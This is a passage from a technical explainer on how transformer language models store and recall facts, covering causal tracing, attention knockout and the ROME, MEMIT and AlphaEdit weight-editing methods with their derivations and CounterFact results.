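# Localising facts and factual edits to tokens in transformer attention

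## How a transformer recalls a fact, and two meanings of "key" and "value"

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most current ones are transformers, a 2017 design that alternates attention layers, which move information between words, with feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. After training on enough text, a transformer completes "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". It has no database, so the fact must be stored somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual localisation means trying to find where a fact is stored, and factual editing means trying to change one fact without changing the others.

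Researchers write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit replaces o with a new object o*, such as Paris. The example and much of the field's vocabulary come from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), who worked on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers), both small by present standards.

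### From ten tokens to "Seattle"

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. The slides for Meng and colleagues' paper show the name split into three tokens, "Space", "Need" and "le". Every other word is one token, so the prompt has ten tokens, and the last subject token is "le", at position 4.

An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector. From then on every position i carries a running vector $x_i$, the residual stream, and each layer ℓ adds two terms to it, the attention output $a_i$ and the feed-forward output $m_i$:

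$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, where what one layer adds persists unless a later layer cancels it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) builds on this persistence, which lets attention heads recover information that a much earlier layer wrote at one token.

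After the last layer L, the model takes the vector at the final position ("of", position 10) and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. The product holds one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, x_{10}^{L})$$

The name is at positions 2 to 4, the model produces the answer at position 10, and attention is the only part that moves information between positions.

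### One attention head

Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and add their outputs. A head works in a small space of dimension $d_h$, often 64 or 128. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value from the residual stream (the label "att" marks the last two as attention vectors):

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k^{\text{att}}_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v^{\text{att}}_i = W_V x_i$$

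The query at position i, multiplied with the key at position j, gives a score for that pair. A softmax over all j turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k^{\text{att}}_j}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{ij}\right)$$

The head then sums the values with these weights and maps the sum back into the residual stream with a matrix $W_O$:

$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, v^{\text{att}}_j = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

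Elhage and colleagues wrote the output in this second form because it separates two functions. The query and key matrices determine which tokens a head attends to, and the product $W_O W_V$ determines what effect an attended token has. For example, if a head at "of" puts a weight of 0.6 on "le", it adds $0.6\, W_O W_V x_4$ to the stream at "of", regardless of how that weight arose.

Attention patterns are easier to inspect than values. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it, but the value is a dense vector whose coordinates need not correspond to anything a person could name. A plot can therefore show that "of" attends strongly to "le" without showing what information moved from "le" to "of". That information could already be the answer, "Seattle", or it could be several facts about the Space Needle from which the head's weights extract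 the city.

The remaining term, $M_{ij}$, is the causal mask. It equals 0 when j is at or before i and −∞ when j comes later. Since the exponential of −∞ is zero, later positions get no weight. At "Space", the name could still be "Space Shuttle"; it is complete only at "le". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studies this position because it is the only subject position that attends to all the others. Tokens after the name can also attend to all of it.

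The mask has another consequence, which is easier to miss. The vectors at "le" cannot depend on any word that follows, so "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle was designed by" produce identical states at position 4, in every layer. Whatever the model retrieves there, it retrieves before the relation has appeared, and some later step has to select the city from the rest. (A prompt that puts the relation before the subject escapes this argument.)

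### One feed-forward layer

The feed-forward layer, or MLP, has two weight matrices with a non-linear function σ between them:

$$m_i = W_{proj}\; \sigma\big(W_{fc}\, \gamma(x_i + a_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the stream as it enters the layer, $a_i$ is the attention output of the same layer, and γ is a normalisation step. (GPT-J runs the two sublayers in parallel, so its MLP does not receive $a_i$.) $W_{fc}$ expands the vector, typically to four times its width, and $W_{proj}$ returns it to its original width. No index j appears because the MLP computes its output at each position using only the input at that position.

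Many researchers treat this layer as a lookup table. In one version, each neuron is a separate entry. Its input weights detect a pattern, and its output weights are what it contributes when the pattern occurs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) traces this version to work from 2021. Meng and colleagues instead define keys and values for the layer as a whole. The memory key k is the vector that enters $W_{proj}$, and the memory value is the vector that comes out, $W_{proj}k$.

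Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, a teaching page from David Bau's laboratory, explain how one matrix can hold many such pairs. Add up the outer products of the values and keys:

$$W = \sum_n v_n k_n^{\top}$$

If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by $k_1$ returns exactly $v_1$. If they overlap, the result also includes parts of other values. For example, if two unit keys have a dot product of 0.3, looking up the first returns $v_1 + 0.3\,v_2$. A matrix can store more pairs than its rank only if some keys overlap, and because of this overlap, a change made for one subject can affect others.

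### The two senses side by side

Both kinds of layer thus have "keys" and "values", but the terms refer to different objects in each. Confusing them is the most common mistake on this subject, and Meng and colleagues warn in a footnote that their keys and values are "Unrelated to keys and values in self-attention".

| | Attention key and value | Memory key and value |
|---|---|---|
| Found in | every attention head | a weight matrix read as a lookup table, usually $W_{proj}$ |
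| Key | $W_K x_i$; sets how much later tokens attend to position i | the input to the matrix; selects what the matrix returns |
| Value | $W_V x_i$; what attending tokens receive | the output of the matrix; for $W_{proj}$, it joins the stream at the same position |
| Acts across positions | yes | no |
| Kept in the KV cache | yes | no |

The KV cache in the last row stores the attention keys and values of text the model has already processed, and the model reuses them when it produces later tokens.

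Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), the method of Meng and colleagues, builds an edit key k* from the subject's last token and changes $W_{proj}$ in one layer so that k* yields a chosen output, the edit vector v*. The edit does not change $W_K$ or $W_V$, so saying that ROME "inserts a key" at "le" can mislead readers into thinking that it directly changes how strongly later tokens attend to "le". The edit changes $m_4$ and therefore the residual stream at "le" in all later layers, which compute their attention keys and values from that stream. The attention keys change as a side effect, but the definition of the edit does not determine by how much.

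### Four ways of looking inside

Causal tracing, as Meng and colleagues practise it, takes three runs of the model. The clean run records every internal state. In the corrupted run the experimenters add random noise to the embeddings of the subject tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, and the probability of "Seattle" drops. The last run keeps the noise but resets a single state to its clean value, for example the stream at "le" in one middle layer. The probability that returns is the indirect effect of that state:

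$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}[o] - P_{\text{corrupted}}[o]$$

A large effect shows that the state carries enough information to restore part of the answer, but not that the layer's own weights store the fact, because the state accumulates the outputs of all earlier layers.

The result also depends on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the feed-forward trace on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. They swapped the subject for a similar one, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower, instead of adding noise, and the clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. On these factual prompts, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as swapping did, however many neighbouring layers they restored at once. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, though, swapping tokens gave the sharper concentration.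 Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text never produces, but they do not call the noise results illusory. Meng and colleagues report that their traces hold up under different noise settings, while *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes the corruption as highly sensitive to the noise level, because with slightly less noise the model can still produce the right answer. A trace with swapped names is safer evidence for a claim about one particular layer.

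Attention knockout, from Geva and colleagues, blocks attention between chosen tokens. To stop "of" from attending to "le", they set the mask entry for that pair to −∞ in every head of a layer and measure how far the probability of the answer falls. This shows where information moves directly between two positions, but not what the information is. It can also miss information that travels through a token in between, or that may have reached "of" in earlier layers, which is why they block a window of layers at once (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J). Ferrando and colleagues caution that in both tracing and knockout, later components sometimes compensate for an intervention, so a small effect is weak evidence that a component does nothing.

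The logit lens reads an intermediate state without changing the model. It multiplies the state by $W_U$ as if it were the final one, and lists the tokens with the highest scores. Geva and colleagues applied it to GPT-2's layer 40 state at the last token of "Iron Man" and found "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger" and "Stark" among the top tokens. The reading is approximate, especially in early layers, whose vectors may not follow the same format as the last layer's. On some models it gives no plausible tokens, and researchers then train a small correction for each layer (the tuned lens). Even a good reading shows only that the information is present, and an intervention is needed to test whether the model uses it.

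Direct logit attribution works because the final vector is a sum. Multiplying each head's or MLP's output at the last position by the column of $W_U$ for "Seattle" gives that component's contribution to the "Seattle" logit, and a head's contribution can be split further by the position it attended to. Adding a constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax output, so differences, such as a component's contribution to "Seattle" minus its contribution to "Paris", are more informative than single scores. The method has a large limitation for localising facts, because it gives no direct credit to a feed-forward layer that writes the crucial information at "le". The prediction is made at "of", so the credit goes to whichever head moved the information there.

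### CounterFact and the editing scores

Most editing experiments use CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built from 21,919 false statements, such as one that puts a landmark in the wrong city. Each record contains a subject, a relation, the true object o, a false object o*, two paraphrases of the prompt, and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects for which o is also true. For the Space Needle, a neighbour would be another landmark in Seattle.

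The usual scores are percentages of cases:

- Efficacy (success) counts the edited prompts for which o* is now more probable than o.
- The paraphrase score (generalisation) applies the same test to the reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score (specificity) counts the prompts about neighbours for which o is still more probable than o*.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Plain fine-tuning of one layer in GPT-2 XL scored 100 on efficacy and 87.9 on paraphrases but only 40.4 on neighbours, for an overall 65.1. The model learned the new city but also placed many other landmarks there. An older question-answering test, zsRE, did not reveal this damage because it checks specificity on unrelated facts, where the same fine-tuning scored 23.2 and the untouched model scored 24.2.

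Meng and colleagues say on their project page that these scores are meant to distinguish "knowing" from "saying". A model that has only learned to repeat "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" fails when asked how to get to the tower from Berlin. But the scores only compare two probabilities, so an edit can count as a success even if the model's actual answer is a third city. GPT-2 XL also prefers the false object in 22.2% of cases before any edit, so a good part of the dataset had no correct fact to replace. Geva and colleagues avoid this problem in their work on recall by keeping only prompts that the model completes correctly, about 1,200 for each model.

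### Two kinds of edit, and what researchers dispute

ROME edits the model's weights, so the change applies to every later text that mentions the Space Needle. The edited token is the one whose memory key the edit is built on, normally "le", the last token of the subject. A prompt edit leaves the weights alone and changes the input, for example by replacing "Seattle" with "Paris" in a passage that places the Space Needle in Seattle. The edited token is then the replaced one, which is the object of the fact, and the change lasts as long as the passage stays in the context. Because of the causal mask, a prompt edit can change states only from the replaced token onward, including the attention keys and values in the cache.

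Researchers disagree about which weights store facts. Meng and colleagues place facts in the middle feed-forward layers and argue that attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues agree that feed-forward layers enrich the subject, but they also found heads whose own weights map a subject to its attribute, and concluded that attention stores facts too. Another dispute is whether the layer where tracing finds a fact is the best one to edit. Peter Hase and others reported in 2023, in work that Kowshik and Feucht summarise, that tracing results gave no insight into which layer was best to edit. It is also unclear whether an edit overwrites the old fact. ROME alters one matrix in one layer, and its success score only measures whether "Paris" becomes more probable than "Seattle", so "Seattle" could still be stored in the weights that the edit didn't change.

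## The case that facts are stored in feed-forward layers at the last subject token

Most research on where language models keep facts builds on or disputes a hypothesis that Kevin Meng, David Bau, Alex Andonian and Yonatan Belinkov put forward in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a middle feed-forward layer receives a vector at "le", the last subject token, that identifies the Space Needle. The layer outputs properties of the Space Needle that the model has memorised, including its city. Several middle layers do this in turn, and their outputs add up in the residual stream. Attention in the high layers then copies the sum to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next token.

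Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could hold any fact equally well. They based this on 2021 work in which swapping adjacent layers of a transformer barely changed its behaviour. The conjecture makes the hypothesis easy to test, because researchers can write a false fact into a single middle layer and check whether the model behaves as if it had learned that fact.

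### The tracing experiment

Tracing only works on facts that the model already has. Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue prompts about true facts from CounterFact, and kept a text only if the model produced the correct object before any other capitalised word. They cut each text just before the object and drew 1,000 of the resulting prompts at random.

In the clean run, the model gives the correct next token an average probability of 27.0%. This is low for facts the model supposedly stores, and all the effects below are fractions of it. In the corrupted run, noise on the subject's embeddings lowers the average to 8.47%, with ten noise samples for each prompt. The total effect is the difference between the two averages, 18.6 percentage points.

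The experimenters then restored one vector at a time, for every token at each layer. The ten-token Space Needle prompt would require 480 restorations in a 48-layer model.

Restoration has a strong effect at two sites. The late site, the last token of the prompt in the last layers, is unsurprising because the model computes its answer there. The early site, the last subject token in the middle layers, was the new finding. Restoring a single vector there, in layer 15 (counting from 0), recovers 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise removed. The vector has this effect even though the question usually comes later in the prompt and so cannot influence it.

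Meng and colleagues tested whether the last subject token matters only because it is the last token with noise on it, and so the last chance to repair the damage. When they added noise to the following token too, the effects shrank somewhat but stayed in the same place.

The averages hide exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric it is "Mitsubishi", and for the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mainly on "Madame". In one low-confidence case, no token of the name was decisive, and the prediction that the person played the piano apparently came from the word "performing". In these traces, recall usually happens at the last subject token, but it can happen earlier when the first word of the name already indicates the answer.

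### Feed-forward outputs against attention outputs

Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention layers separately to find out which kind of layer caused the effect at the early site. Restoring a single layer's output usually had a negligible effect, so they restored the outputs of ten consecutive layers at a time.

Restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the right answer's probability, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more. The best window there, centred on layer 32, raised the probability of the right answer to 16.5%, about eight points above the corrupted run.

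The feed-forward peak is centred on layer 17 and, with a window of ten layers, covers layers 13 to 22. This is a fifth of the network, so the experiment can't narrow the effect to a single layer. The peak also depends on corrupting the input with noise, and it nearly disappeared when Zhang and Nanda swapped names instead.

The severing experiment is the best evidence that the feed-forward layers do something essential at this point. It works like this:

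1. Record the feed-forward outputs at "le" during the corrupted run.
2. Start a new corrupted run and restore the clean vector at "le" in one layer, as before.
3. Hold the feed-forward outputs at "le" at their recorded, corrupted values, so that the later feed-forward layers can't respond to the clean vector.
4. Compare the probability that returns with the result of the ordinary restoration.

The effect disappears in the lowest layers. A clean vector there helps only if later feed-forward layers can process it, which suggests that it identifies the subject but doesn't yet contain the answer. The effect survives almost intact in higher layers, so the vector there already holds the information the rest of the model needs. The middle feed-forward layers must have added that information. The experimenters found no such transition when they froze the attention outputs instead.

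Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, repeated the test on GPT-J with 501 facts that the model predicts correctly. Freezing attention at the last subject token left the curve where it was, while freezing the feed-forward layers opened a large gap that narrowed after layer 8. (In ordinary traces of GPT-J, attention in the first few layers has a larger part than in GPT-2 XL.)

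By freezing attention at the subject token, the experimenters ruled out a large role for attention in retrieving the fact at "le". They didn't test what happens when a head at "of" reads from "le", and such a head could add knowledge from its own weights as it moves the information.

### Deriving the edit

The claim that a layer stores a fact concerns its weights, but tracing changes activations, so Meng and colleagues designed ROME to test this claim. They describe ROME as a tool for understanding storage, not a practical way to update models, since it changes one fact at a time.

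ROME treats the matrix $W_{proj}$ of one middle layer, W for short, as a lookup table. Put the memory keys it already holds side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their memory values as the columns of V. Assume that training has found the W that reproduces these pairs with the least squared error. Setting the derivative of $\|WK - V\|^2$ to zero gives

$$W K K^{\top} = V K^{\top}$$

The edited matrix $\hat{W}$ should keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible and also return the edit vector v* exactly when it receives the edit key k*. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint, $\hat{W}k^* = v^*$. Its solution uses a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers, which adds a term for the constraint:

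$$\hat{W} K K^{\top} = V K^{\top} + \Lambda k^{*\top}$$

Subtract the first equation from the second and write C for $KK^{\top}$. The unknown values V drop out, and what remains is $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k^{*\top}$. Since C is symmetric, multiplying by its inverse gives the update:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}$$

Applying both sides to k* and demanding the result v* fixes Λ:

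$$\Lambda = \frac{v^* - Wk^*}{(C^{-1}k^*)^{\top}k^*}$$

The numerator is the output the edit requires minus the output of the old matrix. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

C is the uncentred covariance of the memory keys, up to a constant factor that cancels out of the update. The keys that training stored are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from a sample. They ran Wikipedia articles through the model and used 100,000 memory keys, taken from all tokens and not only from subject names.

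In a two-dimensional example, let W be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let C = diag(4, 1), so that stored keys are typically twice as large in the first coordinate as in the second. The subject's key is k* = (2, 1), and the edit should map it to v* = (0, 3).

- Dividing each coordinate of k* by the matching entry of C gives $C^{-1}k^*$ = (0.5, 1).
- The denominator is 0.5 · 2 + 1 · 1 = 2.
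- The old output is (2, 1), so the required change is (0, 3) − (2, 1) = (−2, 2).
- Half of that is Λ = (−1, 1).

The edited matrix is then

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and it maps (2, 1) to (0.5 · 2 − 1 · 1, 0.5 · 2 + 2 · 1) = (0, 3), as required.

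Many other matrices also map (2, 1) to (0, 3), and C selects this one. Without C, the same construction gives the update $(v^* - Wk^*)k^{*\top}/(k^{*\top}k^*)$. This is also exact for k* but puts most of the change on the first coordinate, where the stored keys are large. The total squared change in the matrix's outputs over the stored keys is 5.44 without C and 4 with it. ROME changes these outputs less because it puts the change where the existing keys are small. It still changes the output for any key that overlaps with $C^{-1}k^*$, and the edit share α(k) measures how much.

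Later papers sometimes omit C from ROME's update. With C, the update minimises the average disturbance to other facts, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular fact is preserved. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) print the update without C and then object that it has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts, which is true only of the formula they print.

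### Choosing the key and the value

The formula needs k* and v*, and Meng and colleagues obtain them in quite different ways. The key comes from running the model. They feed it text that ends with the subject's name and record the vector that enters $W_{proj}$ at the last subject token. This vector changes somewhat with the words before the name, so they put N short random texts $x_j$, generated by the model itself, in front of the subject s and take the average:

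$$k^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} k(x_j + s)$$

The description of the method gives 50 prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the implementation notes give ten of 5 tokens and ten of 10 tokens. The exact number seems to matter little. Longer or more prefixes kept the overall score within 0.1 of the standard setting's 89.2, though using no prefix lowered it to 86.1.

ROME finds an entry using a key that represents the subject, here the Space Needle, but not the relation, here its location. The new output therefore has to encode the new city along with everything else the old output encoded about the building.

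That is why the value needs an optimisation. Meng and colleagues force the feed-forward output at the last subject token to equal a trial vector z, leave all weights alone, and adjust z by gradient descent:

$$v^* = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_{m:=z}\big[o^* \mid x_j + p\big] \;+\; D_{KL}\Big(P_{m:=z}[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\Big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\Big)$$

Here "m := z" marks the model with the forced output. The first term is small when the model completes the prompt p, "The Space Needle is located in the city of", with "Paris". The second penalises any change in the model's predictions for a neutral prompt p′, "Space Needle is a". Without it, the optimiser could find a vector that makes the model output "Paris" but no longer identify the Space Needle as a tower. The search takes at most 20 steps, and a whole edit of GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one graphics card.

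A successful edit is also weaker evidence of where the model stored the original fact, because v* is optimised to make the later layers answer "Paris". Gradient descent might find such a vector even at a place where the model does not normally keep the fact. The edit therefore shows that this layer can hold a fact in a form the rest of the model can use, but not that it held "Seattle" before.

### What the edits achieved

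Meng and colleagues edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL and tested 7,500 CounterFact records. They also tested 2,000 records on GPT-J. They compared their method with constrained fine-tuning, which limits how much any single weight can change, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn a gradient into an edit.

| Model and method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
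| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 | 23.6 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 | 68.7 |
| MEND | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 | 63.2 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

All the methods can make the model repeat the new fact, but only ROME also carried it over to other wordings while leaving most facts about neighbouring subjects unchanged. Its neighbourhood score on GPT-2 XL is within three points of the unedited model's. The edit is weaker on paraphrases, where the new object is on average 62.7 percentage points more probable than the old one, compared with 97.9 on the original prompt.

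The two fine-tuning baselines also changed only a $W_{proj}$ matrix in one layer, so a good edit depends on how the editor changes the weights as well as on choosing a feed-forward layer.

The generated text supports the scores. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include "the stunning Loch Lomond", linking the new location to information about Scotland already in the model. Other edits distorted the model's description of the subject. When ROME made Microsoft the developer of the video game Sonic Drift 2, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift, and the penalty on "Space Needle is a" is meant to prevent it. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from 50 edits and were 1.8 times as likely to choose ROME's text as constrained fine-tuning's when judging which was more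 consistent with the new fact. They also found ROME's text somewhat less fluent, a difference that the automatic fluency measure had not shown.

ROME's edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" doesn't change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so changing both takes two edits. We would expect this if the feed-forward layers act as a lookup table, because the second prompt has a different subject and therefore a different key.

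The most direct test of the localisation claim is to repeat the edits at different layers and tokens, as Meng and colleagues did for each combination of the two in GPT-2 XL, varying the prompt token from which they took the key. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where both generalisation and specificity were highest in the middle layers. Edits using keys from earlier or later tokens failed on paraphrases, changed facts about neighbouring subjects, or both. Generalisation peaked at layer 18, next to the centre of the feed-forward effect in the traces.

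This is strong evidence for the choice of token, since moving the key even to a nearby token makes the edit worse. It is weaker evidence for the choice of layer, because the match is between two averages over many facts and the later results of Hase and others count against it.

### What is left for attention

On this view, attention moves information between tokens but does not store facts. In the early layers, heads at the last subject token gather the pieces of the name, so that "le", the last token of "Space Needle", comes to represent the whole name. In the late layers, heads at the last token of the prompt copy the retrieved fact from "le".

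If facts are stored in feed-forward layers at the last subject token, changing the late attention heads should alter the model's response to a particular prompt without altering the stored fact. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of layer 33 in GPT-2 XL, near the centre of the late site, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model completed the training prompt correctly but still described the tower as a symbol of France when asked what it was. After a ROME edit, it called the tower the symbol of Rome.

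The result fits the hypothesis, but the comparison is uneven because they edited attention with constrained fine-tuning and the feed-forward layer with ROME's closed-form update. Constrained fine-tuning had also generalised badly in a feed-forward layer, with a paraphrase score of 48.7, so the method rather than the location may explain part of the failure.

### MEMIT: many edits over several layers

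Writing facts successively into the same matrix soon fails. On GPT-J, ROME held up well for ten successive edits but had begun to degrade by 32. Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer (MEMIT), the successor by Meng and colleagues, writes a whole batch at once and spreads the change across the layers identified by the severing test, which are layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it first uses an optimisation like ROME's to find the vector that the residual stream should contain at the last subject token after layer 8. It then updates layer 3 to supply one sixth of the missing change. Because this alters the inputs to every later layer, MEMIT runs the model again before updating layer 4 to supply one fifth of what is still missing. Layer 5 supplies one quarter of the remainder, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. If every step worked perfectly, each layer would contribute one sixth of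 the total change.

Within one layer, the update for a batch with keys $K_1$ is

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where each column of R is the change one fact still needs from this layer, and $C_0$ is the covariance of the old keys times a weight λ. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes the relation to ROME neatly: both methods preserve old pairs and memorise new ones, but ROME demands an exact match for the new pair, while MEMIT only minimises the error. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0$ = diag(4, 1), MEMIT's formula would take the output two thirds of the way, from (2, 1) to about (0.67, 2.33). A larger λ protects old facts better and moves the new ones less. On GPT-J the best compromise was around 10,000, and the standard setting is 15,000.

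With small batches of edits, ROME generalises slightly better than MEMIT, whose rule is softer, and Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME's exact constraint. MEMIT did better with 10,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, scoring 98.9 on efficacy, 88.6 on paraphrases and 73.7 on neighbours, while ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, scored near 50 on all three. On GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, MEMIT's overall score was 82.0. MEMIT also worked for true facts. After an edit with 289 facts about stars, GPT-J named the right constellation for 86% of them, up from 53%.

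MEMIT also repeated the test of where to edit on a larger scale. Editing late feed-forward layers or attention layers did considerably worse than editing the feed-forward layers from the severing test. Spreading the edit over more layers improved all three scores. This is consistent with recall building up over a range of layers, and it suggests that ROME's use of a single layer is a convenience of the method rather than evidence of where the model stores facts about the Space Needle.

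### Editors that still use this picture

Researchers now call this family of methods "locate-then-edit", and it is still widely used. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (October 2026) uses MEMIT to represent the family and describes facts as linear key-value memories in the feed-forward layers, read at the last subject token. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies a descendant of MEMIT to commonsense knowledge in small models.

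The descendant with the most attention is AlphaEdit, which Fang and others published in 2025. It keeps the location, the keys and the values of the earlier methods and changes only how the update treats old facts. Where ROME makes the disturbance of old keys small on average, AlphaEdit tries to make it zero. From a sample of keys to preserve, it computes a matrix P that projects onto the directions those keys don't use, so that $Pk_0 = 0$ for every preserved key $k_0$. It then adds ΔP to the weights instead of Δ:

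$$(W + \Delta P)\,k_0 = Wk_0$$

The method works only if such unused directions exist. In the two-dimensional example, the old keys fill both dimensions, so P would be zero and AlphaEdit could not change anything. In a real layer, with thousands of dimensions, the sampled keys leave some directions almost unused.

Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with 2,000 successive edits and confirmed its main scores. On Llama 3 8B, they measured 99.3 for efficacy and 93.4 for paraphrases, but the neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 to 69.0. The exact guarantee for the sampled keys evidently doesn't extend to all neighbours of an edited subject.

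Their tests on newer models are more informative about the storage claim itself. On Qwen2.5 (3 billion parameters) AlphaEdit reached 99.8 on efficacy and lost only four points on neighbours, so the approach also works outside the GPT models on which Meng and colleagues developed it. On Gemma 2 (2 billion) efficacy reached only 45.3. Suresh and Hariharan attribute this failure to an extra normalisation step after each feed-forward layer. The editing methods are designed for models in which a change in the output of $W_{proj}$ goes straight into the residual stream, but in Gemma 2 the normalisation rescales it first. This diagnosis is plausible, but they did not confirm it by examining the edited model's internal activity. Their result on Phi-3, an efficacy of 48.9, is weak evidence about editing, because the unedited model already scored 46.4 and could hardly distinguish right objects from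 wrong ones in their setup.

Large numbers of edits remain a problem. After 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to between 48 and 50 in all four models they tested, no better than chance. GPT-J's efficacy was back at 97.8 after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain and which may be an artefact of the evaluation. They also found that edited models often wrote incoherent text even when the probability scores were excellent, and could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

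Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, offer a reason why such damage might be hard to avoid. They trained a two-layer transformer on facts about 2,048 artificial entities arranged in rings, such as which entity is two steps clockwise from another. The trained model's internal vectors reproduced the rings. When they changed one fact with ROME, the vectors of entities that the edit had not mentioned also moved, and the ring lost its shape. The damage was greater when the edit moved an entity further from its old place. They saw similar distortions in how pretrained Llama and Mamba models represent the days of the week. A two-layer model has no middle layers, so the experiment can't show where larger models store facts. But it is evidence against taking the lookup table too literally, as a list of entries that an editor can replace one at a time.

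## The case that attention heads store facts too

Meng and colleagues' severing test froze attention at "le" but did not show what a head at "of" adds when it reads from "le". If the head's value and output matrices already link the Space Needle to Seattle, the head stores the fact as much as a feed-forward layer could. Geva and colleagues traced how information travels through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to the end of the prompt, and they argue that heads often store facts this way.

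### Three steps from the subject to the answer

In their account, early feed-forward layers first add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token. Information about the relation then reaches the last token of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the one attribute that matches the relation.

To measure the enrichment, Geva and colleagues collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and kept the informative tokens, about 1,100 per subject. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the last subject token and counted how many of its top 50 tokens were in that set. The share approached 50% in the upper-middle layers. For the average of the subject's raw token embeddings, it was only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the enrichment happens inside the network. Zeroing the outputs of ten early feed-forward layers at the last subject token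 lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The two camps agree up to this point, except that Geva and colleagues emphasise the lowest layers more.

Attention knockout shows the order of the other two steps. Blocking the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. The subject information reaches the last token in the same range of layers whether the prompt opens with the subject or names it later.

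These percentages are somewhat inflated. In GPT-like models, blocking attention to the first token of a text harms predictions whatever that token is, and many of the prompts begin with the subject. When the first token was left unblocked, blocking the rest of the subject reduced the prediction's probability by up to 40% instead of 60%, though both peaks remained. Geva and colleagues also left only one subject token unblocked at a time. The prediction usually held if that token was the last one, and otherwise typically lost 50% to 100% of its probability. This supports the feed-forward account's focus on the last subject token.

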